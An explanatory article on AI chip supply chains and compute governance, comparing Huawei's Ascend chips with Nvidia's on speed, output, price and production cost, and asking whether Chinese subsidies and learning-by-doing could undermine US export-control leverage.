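# Could subsidised foreign chip production end the US lead in AI computing power and weaken compute governance?

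## Why does control over AI depend on who makes the chips?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's B300 or Huawei's Ascend 950. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres, and their combined calculating capacity is called compute. It is measured either in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same peak arithmetic speed.

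More compute has fairly reliably produced better models, so developers keep buying more of it. The amount used to build notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes this growth mainly to larger chip purchases, because the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

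Nearly all of the best chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which buys its most important machines from one company in the Netherlands. American firms design most of the chips, and the United States and its allies decide where chips and machines may go. Many proposals for governing AI are based on the assumption that this arrangement will last. State-backed chipmakers, above all in China, are trying to build a chip supply that the United States and its allies do not control.

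### How an AI chip is made

Chip production begins with design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Google decide what the chip should do, describe its circuits in the abstract, and use specialised software to turn that description into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The engineers draw the layout for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. Newer nodes fit more transistors on the same area, though the nanometre figure no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. The engineers work from technical data that the factory supplies for its own process, so the finished design does not fit a rival's.

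Most chip designers own no factory, so they send their layouts to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is China's leading one. The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, then prints a pattern on it by shining ultraviolet light through a mask that works like a stencil. This printing step is called lithography. The foundry then etches away the material the pattern leaves bare and repeats the process for the next layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A foundry without them can print finer patterns on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by printing one layer in several passes, but this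 is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error.

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps in sequence, and a flaw in any of them can ruin it. The yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random with density D, the probability that a chip of area A has none is roughly e^(−DA), so yield drops sharply as chips get larger. At a density of, for example, 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 45 per cent of four-square-centimetre chips would have no defects, but only about 20 per cent of eight-square-centimetre chips would. AI chips are among the largest made. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that the know-how needed to reach a profitable yield is also hard to copy.

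After fabrication, machines cut the wafer into pieces called dies, and technicians test them and discard the bad ones. A good logic die still cannot do much AI work alone, because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory dies. In the last step, packaging, TSMC sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections.

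Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected market shares for these steps, mostly for 2025:

| Step | Who dominates it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | 74% |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | about 86% |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Leading-edge logic manufacturing | Taiwan, chiefly TSMC | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | essentially all |
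| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |

The Nvidia figure is the most open to dispute in the table. Epoch AI gives Nvidia a little over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use. Its estimate probably differs from the table's because of chips such as Google's, which Google installs in its own data centres and does not sell.

A chip needs all of these inputs, so total output can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest one. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has limited it since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent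 of its advanced logic dies. A country that can make good logic dies but cannot stack memory will therefore produce few AI chips.

No single country, including the United States, controls the whole chip supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that America is home to many of the leading design, software and equipment companies but still relies heavily on Asia for fabrication, memory and packaging. The United States shares control of chips with a group of allies, and that control works as long as the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan cooperate.

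### Why compute became a target of policy

A government that wants to influence how AI develops could act on data, algorithms, the people who build the systems, or compute. The now standard argument for choosing compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities, and it rests on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building with permits, power lines and a lot of land. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and while one user runs a job on it nobody else can. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count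 chips and look up their speed, which nobody can do for a research team's talent. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, which strengthens the other three properties because goods from one factory are far easier to track than goods from fifty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology, where each of the goods that exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

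Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance has weaknesses. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who found it would not necessarily know what was running in it. Algorithms also improve every year, so a given level of ability takes less compute to reach and becomes harder to govern, although the most capable models at any time still need the most compute.

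A second source of chips would weaken some of the four properties more than others. A data centre full of Huawei processors uses as much electricity as any other, and inspectors who got inside could count the processors. But Beijing, rather than Washington, would be able to withhold them.

Policymakers have built or proposed three main instruments on this foundation, and together they make up most of what people mean by compute governance.

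Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain places. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. It and several allies also restrict exports of chipmaking machines. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), extended the rules to rented chips. Data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China now need a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

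A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply to a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Regulators like thresholds because developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, while dangerous abilities may be discovered only after it ends.

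A verification regime is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep to limits on AI. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare it to auditing taxes, rather than writing the tax code or collecting the tax. Belfield's version has an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, and a chips agreement that allows only states that accept the agency's safeguards to import advanced chips.

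Belfield's scheme offers countries access to chips as the reward for joining, so they have less reason to join once they can get adequate chips elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues more generally that governance through hardware depends on a "structural contingency", the concentration of advanced chipmaking, which is not guaranteed to last.

### Cheaper compute, more compute, and sole control of supply

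People often use an American "compute advantage" to mean any of three things, though a country can have one without the others. A cost advantage means that American buyers get the same compute for less money, and the cost gap is the ratio between what two producers spend to make it. An output advantage means that American producers make more compute, and the output gap is the ratio between two producers' annual output. Control of supply means that nobody outside a group can get good chips without the group's permission. Of the three, control of supply gives leverage, which is the ability to influence what others do with AI because they depend on chips one controls.

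Akimitsu has a neat way of showing why cost and control differ. Let C be the cost of a product, p the price of one input, and θ the share of the cost that goes on that input. Then

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ,

so a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. China refines about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chips contain in tiny amounts. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10 per cent price rise would add a hundredth of one per cent to that cost, and nobody would notice. A cut-off is another matter, because a product that needs gallium cannot be made without it at any price. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

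AI chips are a less clear-cut case than gallium because they make up a large share of the cost of AI, so their price matters too. If 60 per cent of a developer's budget goes on compute and compute becomes 3.4 times as expensive, the same work costs about 2.4 times as much in total (0.4 + 0.6 × 3.4). That would badly hurt a private company, but a government that considers the work a matter of national security could pay it.

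Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best chip of 2026 (on an assumed price for the Huawei chip), and that Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents this year against Nvidia's 23 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the revoked US order would have required a report, would need about 43,000 H100s for three months if each reached 30 per cent of its peak speed. That is around 5 per cent of Huawei's output for the year. The true share would be higher, because Huawei's software uses the hardware less efficiently and half of its 2026 chips have slow memory that makes them poorly suited to training. Many of the rest contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output would be held to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's, and the run would then take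 roughly a fifth of a year's production. So the US can no longer prevent a run of that size by refusing to sell chips, despite its large lead in cost and output.

How much this matters depends on what the advantage is for. If the aim is to have the most capable models and the most users, the output gap matters most, and a rival with a twenty-fifth of the compute is a long way behind. But a fairly small independent supply may be enough to defeat efforts to keep some fixed, dangerous level of ability out of a rival's reach, or to get that rival to accept inspections. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a think-tank report, argues that the current shortage gives the United States greater leverage, which seems right in the short run. The shortage also makes a poor chip from another source worth buying.

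### Why China is the main case

Like China, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan subsidise chip factories. A new plant in Arizona or Japan, however, moves production within the group that applies the export controls. It may change how much the allies need each other, but it does not supply chips to anyone the controls are meant to stop.

China is the country that chip export controls are meant to stop, and it is also the country best placed to do without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 China had 15 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI computing clusters, second to the United States with about three-quarters. China has a chip designer in Huawei, a foundry in SMIC and a memory maker in CXMT, but it has no EUV machines. Huawei's chips are already made through a separate manufacturing chain from Nvidia's. Opinions vary widely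 on how self-sufficient China can become. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". Ansari cites one analyst who says Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key segments and another who thinks domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

Sastry and colleagues warned that controls denying China chips strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement. They called the task "incredibly challenging" but said success could eventually leave two separate supply chains and much less scope to govern AI through either.

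## How far behind are Chinese AI chips today?

Most comparisons of Chinese and American AI chips compare Huawei with Nvidia, because Huawei makes roughly 80 per cent of the AI computing capacity that Chinese firms produce, a figure Epoch AI assumes. Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic speed of a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026. Together, these differences produce the twenty-five-fold gap in output. The price gap is much smaller, but a chip's price is a poor guide to its production cost.

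### One chip against another

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, which have the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage when a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory matters less. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer piece by piece and repeatedly fetches its parameters from memory. The 950DT is better suited to decode and training because it has 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

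Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so the gap depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1 petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second), while Nvidia's H100 performs 1.98. With 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly for running finished models, the Ascend 950 reaches 2 petaFLOPS and Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5, or 6.75 times as many. In memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, the 950DT roughly equals the H100 and has half the B300's 8 terabytes per second. Epoch AI concludes from the H100 comparison that Huawei trails by about four years. The lag would look somewhat shorter on memory bandwidth alone.

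The 950 is slower on paper than the Ascend 910C, the chip it replaces. Epoch AI's conversion figures imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100, and a 950 as only 0.5. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025, read this as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity. Epoch AI's explanation, which is compatible with this, is that Huawei probably gave up speed for the better yield of smaller dies. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of the 910C's dies before the US government cut off that supply. The 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres and depends mostly on SMIC. If that is right, the 950 is the better measure of what China can make by itself. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half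 as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next chip, Rubin.

Peak speeds also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software leaves more of the hardware idle. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. Its specifications are about 80 per cent of the H100's, so it delivered roughly three-quarters of the performance they suggest. Software can make a bigger difference than that. In a test of one Nvidia system cited by Epoch AI, switching between two programs for serving models raised output per chip from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (word fragments) per second. The most demanding users have worked with Nvidia's software, CUDA, for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, had 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's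 *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

Huawei compensates for weak chips by wiring more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends over a fast internal network, where Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s in late 2026, with the same peak 4-bit speed as about 1,200 B300s. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but cautions that data going to distant chips in Huawei's largest system passes through shared links that can become congested. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei does not publish the measurements that would show how severe the congestion is.

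In a September 2026 keynote, Huawei's rotating chairman Wang Tao described a simulated cluster of 100,000 chips (reported in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, 杨, 2026). Linking the chips in groups of about 4,000 raised utilisation 2.75-fold over linking them in servers of eight. Servers of eight are a weak baseline, since Nvidia's customers can already buy groups of 72.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Measured by 8-bit speed, Huawei's 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. The average Huawei chip would therefore be about 0.6 times as fast as an H100, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9 times as fast.

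Epoch AI bases its estimate for Huawei on memory, which it considers the scarcest input. It calculates how many chips each source of memory could supply, then adds them up. The last column below uses Epoch AI's conversion rates.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
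| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

The figure for the 910C depends heavily on a few assumptions. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used four stacks in each of about 300,000 older 910Bs and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs. If a fifth of the assembled packages failed, this production used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 working 910Cs, and Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory had spared part of the stockpile in 2025. If Huawei had received 70 per cent of the stacks, the remaining stockpile would make about 150,000 chips instead of 280,000.

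The estimate for Chinese HBM is even more sensitive, because CXMT was due to raise its HBM production sixfold during 2026 and the total depends on the timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the published capacity figures only at the end of each year, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These assumptions are reasonable, but together they cut the estimate by three quarters. Without them, Chinese HBM would support nearly a million 950DTs in 2026.

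The 750,000 figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI notes that its total matches another report, in the *Wall Street Journal*, that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match gives the total some support, but the two figures are not independent because half of Epoch AI's total is also based on Huawei's stated plans. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is no more than 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

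The estimate that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's compute if it had only Chinese memory leaves out the 950PR, because that chip's memory is not HBM. If CXMT supplies the 950PR's memory, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the table's figures imply that chips with Chinese memory, whether HBM or not, would total about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Three-quarters of that compute would be in chips poorly suited to training.

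Huawei and Nvidia are not the only AI chip designers in their countries. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Cambricon's chips as popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance. If Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of Chinese production, the Chinese total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's share of new chips matches its two-thirds share of capacity in use, its 23 million implies about 35 million for all American designers. On these assumptions, China's output is about 3 per cent of America's, so including the other companies changes the comparison little. Faster growth at Cambricon would not necessarily raise the Chinese total, because Cambricon relies on the same foundry and the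 same scarce memory as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and a falling share after that.

### Why the estimates differ

Published counts of Huawei's chips differ by a factor of four for 2025 and by more for 2026.

| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | none given | none given |
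| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4–5% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | none given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

Much of the disagreement over 2025 is about foreign parts. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of export controls. Each 910C needs two dies, so this supply alone would be enough for over 1.4 million chips. With the stockpiled memory, Huawei could plausibly have finished 805,000 chips in a year even if SMIC's production went badly. McGuire knew about the dies but based the median case on the top of the 300,000 to 400,000 range given by people familiar with Huawei's plans.

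McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues. They give a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, but it is for 2026 and counts the chips that CXMT's memory could support. McGuire may have meant another SemiAnalysis publication, but treating 800,000 as double the highest public estimate looks like a mistake, since SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

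The estimates for 2026 differ mainly because they count different kinds of memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 because they thought the foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's count. The two estimates of Chinese HBM supply are close. Patel and colleagues estimated enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimated enough for 240,000, though Epoch AI assumes less memory per chip.

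A later statement from Huawei is evidence against the lowest estimate, though not conclusive. Wang said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of the company's linked 910C systems. If each contained the full 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 chips, nearly twice the Commerce Department's figure for 2025. However, Wang did not give the size of the systems, and some of the chips could date from 2026.

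The disagreement hardly matters when comparing total compute. McGuire's two cases differ by a million chips in 2026, but both put Huawei at 5 per cent of Nvidia or less. It matters more for judging what China could do by concentrating its own chips, since doubling a small supply doubles the number of large training runs it can support.

### Price and production cost

Huawei has not announced a price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys 0.10 teraFLOPS of peak 4-bit arithmetic from Huawei and 0.34 from Nvidia (a teraFLOPS is a thousandth of a petaFLOPS), hence the 3.4-fold gap. If Huawei charged $15,000 instead, the gap would be about 2.5-fold, and at $30,000 it would be about 5-fold. To match Nvidia's performance per dollar, Huawei would have to charge just under $6,000.

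On these assumptions, both chips cost about $5 per gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth. Generating long answers for users consists mostly of fetching data from memory, so a company that mainly does this could get about as much for its money from Huawei, though a company training a large model usually could not.

Few Chinese buyers face that choice, because a B300 cannot legally enter China without a US licence. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. That is weak evidence about value for money, because Nvidia's best chips are shut out of the market.

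Prices also hide what the chips cost to make. If a company keeps a share m of the price as gross margin, the cost of making the chip is the price multiplied by (1 − m). The gap in production cost between Huawei (H) and Nvidia (N) is then

cost gap = price gap × (1 − m_H) / (1 − m_N).

Neither company publishes a margin for these particular chips. If Nvidia's margin is 70 per cent, close to what it has reported for the company as a whole in recent years, and Huawei's is 30 per cent, the 3.4-fold price gap for arithmetic becomes a production cost gap of about 8-fold. Huawei's production cost for memory bandwidth is then 2.3 times Nvidia's, even though the prices are equal. If Huawei sells at cost, the gap for arithmetic is about 11-fold. With a subsidy, Huawei could charge less than the chip costs to make, which would make its price an even worse guide to its manufacturing ability.

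Nvidia's margin also gives it room to cut prices in response. On the same assumption, it could cut the B300 from $40,000 to $12,000 before reaching the cost of production, although that would leave nothing to pay for research. It has little reason to do so while customers want more chips than it can supply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot make enough Ascend chips to meet Chinese demand either, so it may also be charging well above cost. If both companies kept 70 per cent of the price as margin, the cost gap would equal the price gap of 3.4. The actual cost gap can't be determined without knowing Huawei's margin, but it could be below 3.4 only if Huawei's margin were higher than Nvidia's.

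The cost of a finished calculation also depends on electricity and software. Matching one B300's peak 4-bit speed takes 6.75 Ascend 950DTs, which would cost $135,000. If each chip of either make draws one kilowatt, including cooling, and runs for four years on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $2,800 of power. That brings the total to roughly $154,000 for the Ascends and $43,000 for the B300, and raises the cost ratio only from 3.4 to 3.6. If Huawei's software also delivers three-quarters of the relative performance that the specifications suggest, as it did on the 910C, the ratio rises to about 4.8. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that better software would save Huawei's customers more than cheaper electricity would.

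Larger clusters also need more networking equipment, which the chip prices don't include. The connections can use considerable power too; Wang said a new type of optical link would save over 550 kilowatts in a system of 4,096 chips, or about 134 watts per chip.

### The schedule Huawei moved forward

Huawei published its first multi-year schedule for the Ascend line in September 2025, with the 960 due in the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later (Fortune, 2025). Huawei has since sped up. In June 2026 a Huawei executive said that the 950DT would reach the company's cloud service in August instead of the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). At the September 2026 keynote, Wang announced that Huawei would split the 960 into two chips, releasing the 960DT three quarters early and the 960PR one quarter early. The specifications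 for the later chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

| Chip | Date set in 2025 | Date set in 2026 | 8-bit / 4-bit petaFLOPS | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | August 2026 | 1 / 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 / 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 / 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
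| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 / 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | none | 2029 | 7.2 / 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

If Huawei keeps to these dates, early in 2027 it will have a chip that matches the H100's 8-bit speed and has more memory bandwidth than a B300. The 960PR will be four times as fast as the 950 with 4-bit numbers but only twice as fast with 8-bit ones, so the improvement will help more with running models than with training them. The changes make some recent comparisons out of date. Epoch AI's forecast of a 17.5-fold gap in 2027 matches a comparison of Rubin's 35 petaFLOPS with the Ascend 950's 2, but the gap between Rubin and the 960DT would be about ninefold.

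Launching the 960DT earlier will not give Huawei more chips or more total computing power while the supply of fast memory limits production. Each 960DT needs 288 gigabytes, three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026, but performs only twice as much 8-bit arithmetic. Each gigabyte therefore supports a third less arithmetic in a 960DT than in the older chip. Developers would, however, need fewer 960DTs for a large model and could spend less on connecting them. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand.

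### Training large models on Chinese chips

Running a finished model on a new kind of chip is much easier than training one. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks, and a fault in one can halt the rest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. It could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, Epoch AI reports, and it went back to Nvidia. By June 2026 a later model, DeepSeek V4, was running on the Ascend 950, but this does not show that DeepSeek trained it on that chip.

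Huawei had more success with its own models. In 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. They also trained a larger model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascends. It has 718 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed. These runs show that Chinese chips can train large models when the chips' maker does the work, though the runs were much smaller than the largest American ones.

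Wang said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascends, and that no other Chinese chip platform supports pretraining, the first and most expensive stage. The second claim is a sales pitch, but if it is roughly right, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers add less to China's training capacity than their chip counts suggest. Wang did not say how many chips the 40 models had used, and a small model needs far fewer than a leading one.

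DeepSeek has meanwhile returned to Huawei as a customer, buying 160,000 chips according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), a Hungarian news item. On paper, these match 80,000 to 130,000 H100s, depending on the Ascend model. At 30 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in one to two months, if DeepSeek can now make them work together and does not need them to serve its users.

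## How do subsidies lower the cost of making chips?

A subsidy can make chips cheaper in two ways. First, when a government pays part of a producer's bills, the producer can charge less, although the factory uses as much silicon, electricity and labour as before. Second, the money may lead the factory to make more chips, and its engineers usually get better with practice, which lowers the real cost of production even after the payments stop. A wealthy government could keep paying for years, so either effect could put cheap chips on the market, but only the engineers' improvements narrow the gap in manufacturing ability between Chinese and Taiwanese factories.

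### The cost of a working chip

A foundry pays to process a whole wafer but can sell only the dies that work. If a wafer costs W to process and holds N dies, and the yield is Y, then

cost per working die = W / (N × Y), where Y = e^(−AD).

As before, A is the area of the die and D is the density of defects. A larger die costs more because fewer fit on the wafer and a smaller share of them work.

Epoch AI gives an example based on the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of these chips work, there must be about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. Each working large chip would cost about 33 times as much as a working phone chip, despite having only 5.8 times the area.

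The 70 per cent is an assumption, but the same arithmetic gives an idea of how much Huawei gained from the Ascend 950's smaller dies. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Ignoring waste at the edges, a wafer would produce about 19 working 910C dies or 62 working 950 dies, and the smaller dies would provide twice as much usable silicon in total. Actual yields can be higher because designers include spare circuits and can switch off a few faulty ones.

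Suppose processing a wafer costs $10,000. Each working 400-square-millimetre die then costs about $160. If the state pays $3,000 towards each wafer, the foundry's cost falls to $112 per die, but the country still spends $160. If the foundry's engineers instead halve the density of defects, the yield rises to 59 per cent and a working die costs $95 without a subsidy.

Halving the defects would cut the cost of an 800-square-millimetre die by about 65 per cent, but the cost of the phone chip by only 16 per cent. A foundry that makes AI chips therefore has more to gain from practice than one that makes small chips.

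### Learning from experience

A manufacturer may have to throw away 90 per cent of its early output of a new chip, but less than 10 per cent once it has enough experience (Irwin and Klenow, 1994, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*). If wafers cost the same throughout, the cost of a working chip falls to about a ninth of what it was.

Economists summarise this kind of improvement with a learning curve:

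c = c₀ × H^g.

Here c is the cost of a unit, H is experience (usually measured by cumulative output) and g is a negative number. Each doubling of H multiplies the cost by 2^g. The learning rate is the proportion by which the cost falls with each doubling, so it equals 1 − 2^g. If g is −0.36, the learning rate is about 22 per cent.

A newcomer can move down the learning curve quickly, because a producer that has made a thousand wafers needs only a thousand more to double its experience, while one that has made a million needs another million. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a study of memory chips, also finds that learning is strongest early in a product's life.

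For years the standard learning rate for the industry was 28 per cent. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a US Commerce Department study that compared average chip prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. But prices can fall for reasons other than learning, such as new competitors reducing profit margins. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the type of memory that manufacturers now stack to make HBM. They had no data on costs, so they estimated them from prices and market shares, using a model of how firms compete. The learning rates they estimated ranged from 10 to 27 per cent and averaged 20.

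Making more chips does not automatically lower the cost of each one. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on raising yields. It also finds that manufacturers lose some of what they have learned when they move a new process from the place where they developed it to another factory. If a subsidised plant has too few engineers to trace the faults in its wafers, producing more of them may do little to lower its costs.

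Companies can also choose easier products to practise on. Huawei plans to stack logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area, starting with several generations of phone chips before trying it in an Ascend AI chip in 2030. Phone chips are small, so a larger share of them will work while the process is new, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones.

### Whose experience counts

The most detailed recent estimates for logic chips come from Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. They define a foundry's experience at a given process node as

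H = 1 + own output at that node + α × own output at other nodes + μ × foreign output at that node,

where all the outputs are cumulative. The weight α shows how much a wafer made at another node teaches, compared with one made at the same node. The weight μ measures learning spillovers, which are falls in one producer's costs caused by another producer's experience.

Their data are 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey in which chip designers reported what they paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that designers without factories bought worldwide. The economists left out memory chips. The survey records each foundry's country but not the foundry's name, so they treated each country as a single producer, with TSMC representing Taiwan and SMIC representing China. Like Irwin and Klenow, they inferred costs from prices. They allowed for wages, the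 complexity of the chips, and lasting differences between countries and nodes.

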